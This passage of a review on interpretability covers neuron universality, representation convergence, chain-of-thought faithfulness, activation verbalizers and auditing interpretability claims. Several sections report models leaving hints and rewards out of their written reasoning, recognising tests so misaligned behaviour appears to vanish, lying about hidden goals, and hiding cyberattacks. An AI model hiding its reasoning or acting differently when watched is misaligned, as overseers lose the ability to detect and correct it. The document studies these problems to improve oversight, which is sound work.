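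The disagreement is partly about what counts as the same algorithm. Zhong and colleagues relied mainly on outputs and gradients, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues relied mainly on the first layer of neurons. A more abstract description covers more networks but predicts less about each one. At the extreme, Sutter and colleagues proved that a flexible enough map can match almost any network to any algorithm. McCracken and colleagues' account does better because it makes a testable prediction that the number of different circles a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the limit, and their experiments confirmed this.

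### Few shared neurons in language models

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for shared neurons under the most favourable conditions, comparing five GPT-2 models with the same design and training data but different random seeds. Using 100 million tokens of text, they found each neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other models. They then subtracted the highest correlation found after randomly mixing the other model's neurons, and averaged the difference across models. They counted a neuron as universal if the average was above 0.5.

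Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 Medium (1.3%) passed, as did about 1.3% in Pythia-160M and 4.2% in GPT-2 Small. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is arbitrary, but most neurons fell far short of it. Those that passed usually had a clear meaning, such as medical text or a comma just before the current token.

A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), found that more than 80% of universal neurons remained universal later in training. These neurons are rare, but ablating them significantly worsened the models' predictions.

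Two networks can represent the same feature with different combinations of neurons. Suppose one network stores feature A as (1, 0) and feature B as (0, 1), while another stores them rotated, as (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). A probe for A with weights (1, 0) outputs 1 for A and 0 for B in the first network, but 0.6 for A and −0.8 for B in the second. Rotating the probe in the same way restores the original outputs.

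*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that features from networks trained with different seeds matched after a rotation, both in a toy transformer and in Pythia-70M. It predicts that probes, SAEs and steering directions will transfer better than findings about weights or ablated components, as long as researchers correct for the rotation.

Other evidence also suggests that parts recur across networks. Gurnee and colleagues cite induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue a sequence it has already seen. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites 2024 work by Lan and colleagues among the evidence for recurring features and circuits. If the matched features come from SAEs, the comparison also needs a control, because SAEs differ even when trained on the same network, so a low overlap between networks could come from the SAEs.

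### Do whole representations converge?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Their main evidence is that as vision and language models get larger, their representations become more similar in which items are close together.

One way to measure this uses images with captions. For each image, the researcher finds the ten most similar images according to a vision model and the ten captions most similar to its own according to a language model, then counts how many of those images have their caption among the ten. Three matches out of ten would give a score of 0.3.

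Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores even when their representations are unrelated. One reason is width. The score expected by chance for CKA, a popular measure that compares all the activations at once, grows roughly as d/n, where d is the number of activations and n the number of inputs, so wider models look more alike on the same data. The chance score for the nearest-neighbour measure doesn't depend on width. It is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours, which gives 0.01 for ten neighbours and 1,001 inputs.

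The other reason is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two 12-layer models allow 144 comparisons, while two 48-layer models allow 2,304, so the best score is likely to be higher by chance.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs so that images no longer matched their captions, then repeated the comparison, including the choice of the best score. They counted only similarity above what the shuffled data typically produced. Most of the apparent convergence on global measures such as CKA disappeared. The models still agreed on which items were neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

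Agreement on neighbours also depends on the data. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) points out that the original tests used small datasets with one caption per image, but in practice many captions fit an image and many images fit a caption. A vision model might match a car to another in the same pose, while a language model matches it to another of the same make in any pose. Agreement fell when the paper allowed several valid matches, and the upward trend levelled off with newer language models.

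Two other papers from 2026 disagree about how far convergence can go. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues report in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) that no linear map aligns existing vision and language representations. They attribute this to the data and expect it to persist however large models become. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that a rotation, which is a linear map, approximately aligns vision and language models. It compares them in a space based on Jacobians (tables of derivatives), so the two papers may be measuring different things.

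*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that networks' representations can converge up to a rotation. The theorem covers a family of training methods that teach a network to predict one view of something from another. It requires that the different kinds of data depict the same world and that their training pairs link the same states of it. The paper finds that predicting the next token, as ordinary language models do, is a very inefficient way to achieve alignment. Its text encoder, with 109 million parameters, aligned better than language models 660 times larger.

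*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures based on correlation cannot establish what two networks represent, even when the similarity score is high. For example, two networks might both group huskies together, one by the shape of the dog and the other by the snow in the background. Networks that share a representation can also use different circuits. The Clock and Pizza algorithms both start from numbers on a circle and differ only in the computation that follows.

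### What a result says about the next model

The assumption that networks develop the same individual neurons failed in both image and language models, so it is false in general. The assumption that they learn the same circuits was false in the cases tested. Weak universality has held up better on arithmetic, although researchers still disagree about how abstract the shared algorithm is. It has never been shown for behaviour such as deception, which none of these studies tested. For whole representations, the best-supported claim is that different models tend to place the same items near each other.

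Finding a circuit in one model gives developers a reason to look for something similar in its successor, and they can reuse the earlier method to look for it. They still have to repeat the interventions on the new model. They also have to retrain or realign any probe, then test it on labelled examples from the new model, because probes can fail on new kinds of data even within one network.

How much is likely to carry over to a successor model depends on how the developer made it. If training continued from the old weights, the persistence of universal neurons in GPT-2 is mildly encouraging, though that study tracked neurons through ordinary training, not fine-tuning. If the developer trained the successor from scratch, it probably also differs in size, data and design. Gurnee and colleagues found few shared neurons when they changed only the seed, so we have little reason to expect more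 after these larger changes.

Negative results carry over least from one network to another. If a developer searched the old model for a particular deception circuit and did not find it, the new model may still have learned that circuit, or a different one that produces the same behaviour.

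## Do plain-language accounts report what the model is computing?

Repeating interventions and retraining probes for every new model takes time, and someone still has to interpret the results. Reading a plain-language explanation would be much easier. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a separate model can describe another model's activations. Both kinds of explanation can be fluent and convincing without accurately describing what the model computes.

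### Written reasoning and the hint test

A model's chain of thought is the series of steps it writes before its answer. These steps become part of the model's input as it continues, so they can influence the answer. But a reader who treats them as an explanation is assuming that they mention whatever determined the answer.

Researchers usually use hints to test whether a model's written reasoning reports what it is computing. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question, but answers C when the prompt adds that a professor favours C. If the written reasoning argues for C from the facts alone, it has left out the hint that changed the answer.

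Turpin and colleagues ran tests of this kind in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they arranged the example questions so that the right answer was always option A. Cues like this lowered the models' accuracy by as much as 36%, while the models gave other reasons for their answers. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) calls this the foundational demonstration that features of a prompt can influence modern language models without appearing in their explanations.

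Reasoning models, trained to solve problems through long chains of thought, mention hints more often. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described a hint's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without this training. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) reported lower rates, 39% for DeepSeek-R1 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The rate depends on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

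*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that unfaithful reasoning also occurs on standard benchmarks, without planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with different reasoning each time. The assumption that written reasoning mentions whatever determined the answer therefore does not always hold.

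### What models work out without writing it down

Newer models can do some of their work without writing it out. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the user told Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. An analysis of its SAE features suggested that it had already worked out the answer while reading the question.

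In another of their experiments, the user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd number. But the effect was fragile and did not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defended written reasoning in *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"* (2025). A model can follow a simple hint, such as "the answer is C", without writing anything about it. But when a task is too hard to do without intermediate steps, the model has to write some of them down, where a monitor can read them. For example, if a hint gives the answer only as the result of a long calculation, the model will probably have to write out the calculation to use it. *Is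 Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) also argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out that any explanation leaves something out.

How far METR's argument applies depends on what a particular model can do without written reasoning. An auditor can measure this by giving the model the same tasks both with and without it. If the model succeeds only when it writes, the text is probably part of how it computes the answer. Even then, the text may omit an influence that takes no written reasoning to follow, such as a reward for even numbers.

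### How activation verbalizers learn

Activation verbalizers might reveal what a model leaves out of its written reasoning. One type, the activation oracle, answers questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025) trains one from a copy of the model under study. The copy receives a prompt with activations in place of some of the words, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"

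Their training set has about a million examples of three kinds. The oracle answers questions about the instructions a model received, answers yes-or-no questions about a text, or predicts the words just before or after the activations. In each case, the right answer comes from the text that produced the activations. Researchers hope the oracle will also learn to report things the text does not contain. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies problems with the first and third kinds of example.

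A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no questions or labelled answers. It consists of two copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a description z, and the reconstructor turns z back into an activation ĥ. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train them in two stages:

1. Claude reads snippets of text and guesses what a model would be thinking at the end of each. Both copies learn from these guesses, so that the verbalizer starts out writing readable English.
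2. The verbalizer describes new activations and receives a higher reward for descriptions that make ‖h − ĥ‖² smaller. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions.

By explained variance, the measure also used for SAEs, their NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

### Good reconstruction from false descriptions

An accurate reconstruction shows that the description carries information about the activation, but the description can still be false. Suppose a model's activation is (1, 0) for texts about dogs and (0, 1) for recipes. The verbalizer could write "this text is about ships" for the dog texts and "this text is about taxes" for the recipes. Both descriptions are false, but a reconstructor that has learned which activation goes with each one can rebuild both activations perfectly.

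Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders?*, found a similar result with a real model, Qwen2.5-7B. They told Claude to make false statements in the first stage of training, then ran the second stage as usual. The resulting natural language autoencoder (NLA) explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for one trained normally. When Claude later checked the claims against the text, it judged only 0.7% plausible for the NLA trained with false statements and 7.6% for the one trained normally.

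The false descriptions still usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may be enough for a fairly good reconstruction. Training did remove material that carried no information. When Zhang and Turner added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every guess, the sentence disappeared from the descriptions within 100 training steps. Zhang and Turner used one small model and less data than Anthropic did.

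A true statement can also earn no reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The statement "it lies on the horizontal axis" rules out two of the four, but the reconstructor has to give a single answer of length 1. If it chooses (1, 0), its squared error is 0 or 4, an average of 2, which is the same as with no description. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue for a different reward, which gives credit for narrowing down the possible activations. In the paper's experiments, this reward limited the growth of unsupported claims during training.

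### How many of the claims are true?

Anthropic's own evaluation found that NLAs make false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. According to Zhang and Turner, the NLA for Opus 4.6 was right about 64% of the time on themes, 28% on named entities and 24% on details. For example, one explanation correctly identified the text's subject as Korean historical records but named a source that the text did not mention.

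Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading the descriptions for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several positions in the text. They also tried deleting one claim at a time. On average, removing a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the results were too noisy to check individual claims. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) instead reverses a claim and measures how much worse the reconstruction gets. It warns that an edit that changes anything besides the claim can make the claim seem several times better supported.

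Lek and colleagues checked the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models and found that 76% to 93% of the claims in the NLAs' descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the text. One text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but a description offered "Kristopher Ellis" and two other names. The descriptions were still useful enough that another model, given only a description, picked the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time. When Lek and colleagues retrained three NLAs, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved.

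Claims count as "unsupported" here when the text does not support them. This would include a correct report of an unspoken thought, so these figures do not give the error rate for claims about what a model is thinking. Nobody has measured that rate directly, because doing so would require knowing the model's thoughts in advance. Still, a description that invents names is weak evidence for claims that nobody can check.

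Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims by adding a reward for statements that a judge could verify from the text. They used it only briefly at the end of training, because longer use made the descriptions vague. The reward improves accuracy about the text, but it doesn't directly train the NLA to be right about anything else.

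Oracles have a similar reliability problem. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles often guess wrong and answer even when they have little information. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, found that an oracle's stated confidence was useless. For free-text answers, the best guide was agreement among twenty sampled answers. But those answers could also agree because the oracle makes the same guess each time.

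### Does the description come from the activations?

A verbalizer's description may be true even if part of it did not come from the model's activations. If a model reads "United States" and a verbalizer names the dollar as the currency, the verbalizer may have recovered only the country's name and supplied the currency from its own knowledge. Anyone who uses a verbalizer to learn about a model assumes that this has not happened.

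Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They call information privileged if it is available from a model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs. They compared verbalizers' accuracy on six kinds of fact, such as currencies and athletes' sports, with that of the same language model given only the input text and the question. The table shows the averages.

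| Model | Trained verbalizer | Untrained verbalizer | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Reading activations gave no advantage on average, so good scores on these tasks are not evidence of access to privileged information. Li and colleagues also trained a model to recover the input text from the activations. Another model that answered the questions from the recovered text matched the trained verbalizer on most tasks.

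Next, Li and colleagues taught a model facts about invented people, which the verbalizer could not have learned. The trained verbalizer identified a person's country of origin 72% of the time when the person's attributes fitted the name, but only 3% of the time when the attributes were shuffled so that names no longer gave useful clues. After the shuffle, its answers matched the original attributes better than the ones the model had learned. When the attributes were invented words, accuracy was zero.

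They also did the reverse, teaching the invented facts to the verbalizer but not to the model under study. A faithful verbalizer should have scored zero, but the trained one scored between 12% and 45%. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so some answers may have been right by chance, but the invented words could only have come from the verbalizer. The assumption that a description comes from the activations was false in these cases. They covered small models and mostly simple questions.

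### Evidence that verbalizers read more than the text

Later verbalizers did better on a similar set of shuffled facts. The oracles of Karvonen, Chua and colleagues scored about 14% on open models, up from 5% without training, and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. A verbalizer can't report a fact that is missing from the activations it receives, and the researchers suggest that the low scores may partly reflect the models' brittle knowledge of the invented people.

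Other tests use models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of positions. Repeating the text would not produce the word, but a good guesser might infer a word such as "moon" from the hints. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by adding and subtracting the activations of words to form analogies. No single text produced the resulting activation, and the descriptions mostly named the word that completed the analogy.

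In *Telling FIBS* (2026), an oracle that was given activations but no text separated lies about a hidden goal from honest answers, with AUCs of 0.80 to 1.00 across eight models. Its performance varied much more when false alarms were limited to 2%. It then caught 6% of one model's lies and between 13% and 99% of the others'.

Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's author. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its activations than when it read the text. The descriptions therefore revealed information that Qwen did not report when asked. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the information was also available in the text.

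Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to estimate how often Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested. The NLA's descriptions showed signs of suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, including 7 where the model never expressed suspicion. The rate fell when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, but a verbalizer that inferred suspicion from the prompt text alone would produce the same pattern. Stronger evidence came from adding a direction for "being tested" to the activations, which raised the rate on the same prompts. This shows that the descriptions respond to such a direction when it is present, but not that they detect every suspicion that arises naturally.

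*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers including several who developed NLAs, tested whether interpretability tools help explain ordinary behaviour. An AI agent had to predict whether editing a prompt would change a model's response. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread the range of a function with parameters called "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 responses, and renaming them "a" and "b" cut this to 1 in 30. Oracles, NLAs and SAEs did not improve the agent's predictions over reading the transcript alone. The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant feature and the behaviour, but explicitly linked them for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

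They also examined four published cases in which an NLA had suggested the cause of a behaviour. Two older Claude models, given only a description of the behaviour, named the cause within three guesses at least 60% of the time. An NLA's explanation adds little evidence if an auditor would have guessed the same cause without it.

### A case where the text and the activations disagree

Auditors should ask for a test in which the text points to one answer and the activations to another. Li and colleagues suggest using inputs that the verbalizer and the model under study would answer differently, then checking whether the activations change the verbalizer's answer.

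For example, a developer could train one copy of a model on biographies in which Maria Silva plays tennis, and another on the same biographies with rugby instead. Both copies read "My name is Maria Silva", and the verbalizer receives the activations of one copy at a time. If it ignores them and answers "tennis" with probability p and "rugby" otherwise, its average accuracy is

[p + (1 − p)] / 2 = 50%

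It gets both copies right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%. Only a verbalizer that reads the difference between the activations can reliably beat these figures over many names. The verbalizer must not have seen either set of biographies. The developer should also confirm with a probe that the activations contain the fact, because otherwise a failure could come from the model rather than the verbalizer.

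Facts added by training may be easier to read than the causes of ordinary behaviour, so an auditor also needs a test that doesn't rely on added facts. Bazzani and Mossing built one from multiple-choice questions. In each prompt, a black square marked the right option in 30 questions and a wrong one in the last. When Qwen3-8B got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading square to see whether it had caused the error. They then tested whether the NLA's descriptions distinguished the errors caused by the square from the other errors. Every prompt contained the square, so a description that only mentioned it would not separate the two. Scores rose early in training, but then neither further training nor the researchers' improvements to the method raised them. One possible reason is that the activations contain little information about what the model would have answered without the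 square.

Passing either test would show that descriptions depend on the activations, but the model might still not use what they describe. To test whether it does, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the prompt that rewarded even numbers. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's activations. Opus 4.6 then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change. This supports the description, but adding a "penalty" direction might change the answer even if the original description had been wrong. A useful control would be to make the same edit to a description known to be false and check for the same effect.

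## Why the assumptions went untested for years

Zhang and Turner challenged natural language autoencoders in the same year Anthropic introduced them. Older methods went untested for much longer. Researchers drew saliency maps for about seven years before they began to test whether the maps reflect the network.

### How long each test took

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) cites early uses of the methods behind the two oldest assumptions. Researchers were generating images that strongly activate single neurons by 2009 and making saliency maps by 2010. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues showed that many saliency methods can give different maps for two networks with identical outputs. Kindermans and colleagues found that many maps change when the input changes in a way that doesn't affect the network's prediction. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues ablated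 single neurons to test whether those that responded to one class of image mattered most.

Researchers introduced attention for machine translation in 2014 and displayed its weights as links between words. Linear probes followed in 2016. *Zoom In* proposed superposition and universality in 2020, and SAEs became popular for language models in 2023.

| Assumption | In use by | First serious test | Delay in years |
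|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons that respond to one concept are the parts that matter | 2009 | 2018, Morcos and colleagues | 9 |
| Saliency scores track what the network used | 2010 | 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues, Kindermans and colleagues | 7 |
| A large attention weight marks an important word | 2014 | 2019, Jain and Wallace | 5 |
| A probe's accuracy shows what the network represents | 2016 | 2019, Hewitt and Liang | 3 |
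| Superposition explains why neurons look mixed | 2020 | 2022, Elhage and colleagues (toy networks); 2026, Cammarata (image networks) | 2 or 6 |
| Different networks learn the same features and circuits | 2020 | 2023, Chughtai and colleagues | 3 |
| SAE entries are the network's own features | 2023 | 2024, Chanin and colleagues | 1 |

The delay averages 7 years for the three oldest assumptions and 2.25 years for the other four, or 3.25 if only the 2026 test of superposition counts. These averages are biased in favor of recent work, because an assumption from 2023 cannot yet have a delay of more than three years. Counting the assumptions tested within three years is fairer, since even the newest is that old. Researchers tested none of the three oldest that quickly, but at least three of the other four. The delays seem to have shortened, although the table leaves out untested assumptions.

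Some of the dates are also debatable. Researchers applied sparse autoencoders to word vectors in 2017, which would make the last delay seven years. Li, Yosinski and colleagues had compared units across image networks in 2015, five years before *Zoom In* made universality a well-known claim.

### Why the tests came late

Leavitt and Morcos, who both worked at Facebook AI Research, blame an overreliance on intuition. They think researchers too often assumed that a method shows something real about the network and that the examples shown are typical. In their view, the main obstacle is a lack of hypotheses that a result could prove wrong. They also point to methods based on unverified principles, the appeal of pictures, too little measurement, and too few experiments on whether explanations help people.

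People tend to trust a saliency map that highlights what they would have looked at themselves. Edges draw the human eye, so a map that emphasizes them can look right even if it doesn't depend on the network. Experiments with users might have raised doubts earlier. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2017 study by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, in which saliency maps did not help people predict how a network would answer questions about images. In 2020, Alqaraawi and colleagues found only a weak benefit in a similar test.

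Intuition is also unreliable in spaces with thousands of dimensions. Suppose a grayscale image has 10,000 pixels, and each takes a random value from a normal distribution with mean 0 (mid-grey) and standard deviation 1. The most probable image is a uniform grey square. But random images are typically √10,000 = 100 units from that square. Almost all of them are between 98 and 102 units away, and they look like static. Leavitt and Morcos describe a neuron that responds to such noise. A method that searches for the neuron's ideal input may produce the grey square, which looks nothing like the images that normally activate it.

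Without an answer key, researchers were tempted to improve whatever they could measure. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged them by how well they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues call this a tactical error because they didn't know how small the reconstruction error had to be or what an SAE with a smaller error could do. They learned more from predictions that could fail. For instance, they expected probes built from SAE entries to handle new kinds of data better than ordinary probes, but this was mostly false.

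Hand-picked examples did not show how common a finding was. Readers of *Zoom In* could not tell from the car circuit alone whether there were thousands more like it.

In 2017, Radford and colleagues reported another famous example, a "sentiment neuron" in a language model. Donnelly and Roegiest ablated it in 2019, and the network still recognised sentiment about as well as before. This showed that the network did not depend on that neuron alone, though the neuron may still have contributed, since others may have compensated for its loss. Studies of many neurons gave conflicting results. Morcos and colleagues found that networks whose neurons were more selective for one class generalised no better, and sometimes worse. Dalvi and colleagues found that ablating neurons selective for linguistic features did more damage than ablating less selective ones.

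Meanwhile, researchers were already applying the methods. Leavitt and Morcos list nine studies that used saliency methods on medical images, five of them from 2016 or 2017, before the randomization tests. In language model research, much of the field had turned to SAEs because neurons seemed polysemantic, as Tigges and colleagues note, so doubting that view later also meant doubting the tools.

The evidence that researchers gain little from publishing negative results is weaker, because it consists of personal accounts. Chris Potts of Stanford says that most criticism of SAEs had little effect until influential SAE researchers joined in, after which opinion changed abruptly. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a long-standing critic thanks Nanda for announcing a change of direction openly, since "Most people pivot quietly". The same critic calls the outcome "entirely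 foreseeable" and blames a culture of hero worship. These accounts suggest that a negative result gets more attention when a prominent insider reports it, but we can't tell from them how many negative results were never published.

### Hypotheses that could turn out to be false

Leavitt and Morcos recommend that researchers state a specific hypothesis and the result that would contradict it. They advise researchers to be most suspicious of the pictures that feel most intuitive, and to compare them with a baseline such as an edge detector. They also recommend measuring results and, if an explanation is meant for people, testing it on people.

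One study they treat as a model is Bau and colleagues' 2019 work on GANs, which are networks that generate images. The study identified units linked to objects such as windows, then changed those units to control whether windows appeared. This was stronger evidence than a correlation between the units and windows would have been.

Leavitt and Morcos then improve an example hypothesis in steps. It concerns feature-selective neurons, which respond mainly to one feature, such as curves.

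| Version | Hypothesis | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of how networks function | "Foundation" is so vague that no result could contradict it |
| Weak | If selectivity is important, networks should contain selective neurons | This could be false, but selective neurons might exist by chance or have no role |
| Average | If selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, ablating selective neurons should lower accuracy | It names an experiment and predicts the result |
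| Strong | Ablating curve neurons should lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to their selectivity. If networks rely more on combinations of neurons, ablating a curve direction spread over many neurons should do more damage | It predicts the size and location of the damage, and tests a rival explanation |

The strong version also has a hidden assumption, that the damage from an ablation measures the importance of what was removed. If later layers compensate, as McGrath and colleagues found in 2023, the damage may not reflect that importance. Leavitt and Morcos warn that ablation cannot show whether a network needed to learn selective neurons, because the rest of the network learned to work with them. In another study, they avoided this problem by penalizing selectivity during training, and found that networks could largely do without selectivity and sometimes performed better. Their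 strong hypothesis still uses ablation to test whether selectivity is necessary, so adding that training experiment would strengthen it.

### Was the field unusually careless?

Potts thinks interpretability researchers worry about their methods more than people in any other area of AI. He compares them with researchers in post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. Those researchers did not declare a crisis after reports that some apparent breakthroughs in post-training came from contaminated data. Potts thinks interpretability researchers worry because their field's goals are still being worked out, and that other areas could use more of this worry.

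This is Potts's impression, not a measurement, and he is not neutral about the methods, because he helped develop DAS and a benchmark on which SAEs did worse than simple baselines. In August 2024, he also criticized the field for converging on SAEs so rapidly, when he saw no record of successes to justify it. That criticism is compatible with his impression, since researchers can discuss methods constantly and still adopt a popular one too quickly.

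Many of the challenges came from inside the field. Cammarata rejected his own best-known example of superposition. One of the first papers on SAEs for language models, by Cunningham and colleagues, already compared them with random directions. Turner and colleagues at Anthropic acknowledge that they had labeled certain unused connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku as interference "without further evidence", and they have since trained a one-layer transformer to study such connections. Some critics of saliency methods designed better ones, which later turned out to have serious limitations too. Leavitt and Morcos regard this as a normal part of science.

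Research can also reasonably start from a speculative premise. *Zoom In* called universality speculative, and the claim led to experiments that showed where it fails. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic have argued that a young field needs room to explore without fixed benchmarks. Potts has some sympathy with this view, but points out that without benchmarks, ideas from well-known groups get attention regardless of their results, and outsiders struggle to get any. We think a premise can reasonably guide research long before it is safe to base a decision on it, provided that later users repeat the original warning.

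### Google DeepMind and Anthropic change strategy

In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. They were disappointed with their own and others' progress. SAEs still left substantial errors, and interventions were hard to interpret because networks can compensate for damage. Current models also use tools and long chains of reasoning, which makes their computations harder to trace. However, researchers could now study real models for behaviour such as deception or recognising when they are being tested.

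Their main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on this model, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic researchers then subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. Nanda and colleagues mention that the direction may also have contained something related to misalignment, which would be another explanation for the rise, but they doubt it.

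The team now wants researchers to check their work against a *proxy task*, a measurable task on current models that stands in for a real safety goal. It can be as simple as predicting how an intervention will change a model's behaviour. This assumes that success on the task means progress towards the goal. Nanda and colleagues recognise that it might not. For example, a lie detector might do well on a benchmark by catching models that write "I should lie now" but miss strategic deception. They advise researchers to keep looking for such gaps, but *Balancing Rigor and Utility* objects that they don't explain how anyone would notice that a proxy had stopped tracking the goal.

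A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* worries that this way of choosing projects discourages major discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be used. Another replies that most progress comes from modest improvements. Nanda and colleagues agree that some researchers should keep doing open-ended work, but expect too many to choose it because they enjoy it.

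Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now gives more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing models' thinking at different levels of abstraction.

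Lindsey begins by noting that safety investigators now need to find out why models have taken unwanted actions, including cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to hide what they had done. Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less useful. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Methods that inspect activations directly are therefore needed more urgently.

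A change of strategy is weak evidence about any particular assumption. Google DeepMind's team gave up the goal of complete reverse-engineering, but said it could not rule out that others would achieve it with more time. It kept its larger goal of making advanced AI safe and still considers SAEs useful for finding unexpected things. Cammarata abandoned the assumption that superposition explains mixed neurons, but became more optimistic about the original goal of understanding whole networks.

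### Methods that remain in use

In June 2026, after most of the challenges to SAEs, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still called them "a valuable tool". Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, count SAEs, probes and steering vectors among the usual trained tools for detecting and controlling behaviour. In their tests, single neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and steered models about as well as trained methods.

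It is reasonable to keep using a method after one of its assumptions has failed if the task doesn't depend on that assumption. For example, a researcher might use an SAE only to suggest hypotheses, or measure directly whether a neuron steers a model. But clinics that use saliency maps to check an AI's chest X-ray readings depend on a well-placed map being evidence of a correct reading, which it mostly was not in the tests by Chapagai and colleagues.

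## How to audit the assumptions behind an interpretability result

A clinic or an AI developer can check the assumptions behind an interpretability result before relying on it. The eight steps here combine recommendations from recent papers with lessons from earlier failures. The first three require no computation, and sometimes they are enough to show that a result can't support the decision someone wants to base on it.

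| Step | Main choice | Sign that the step has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the claim | Correlation, effect of a change, or what would have happened | The wording goes beyond what the experiment measured |
| 2. List its premises | How finely to divide the argument | Every premise on the list already has evidence |
| 3. Name a refuting result for each | The pass mark | No possible result would change the conclusion |
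| 4. Run a random baseline | What to randomize | The researcher picked the best layer for the real network but not for the random ones |
| 5. Test on a planted answer | What to plant, and how | The test includes no innocent models |
| 6. Compare with the simplest rival | Which rival, and with what help | The rival had less data or tuning |
| 7. Repeat the analysis | What to vary | The report gives only the best run |
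| 8. Match the evidence to the cost of error | Which errors matter, and how rare the target is | An AUC takes the place of a count of false alarms |
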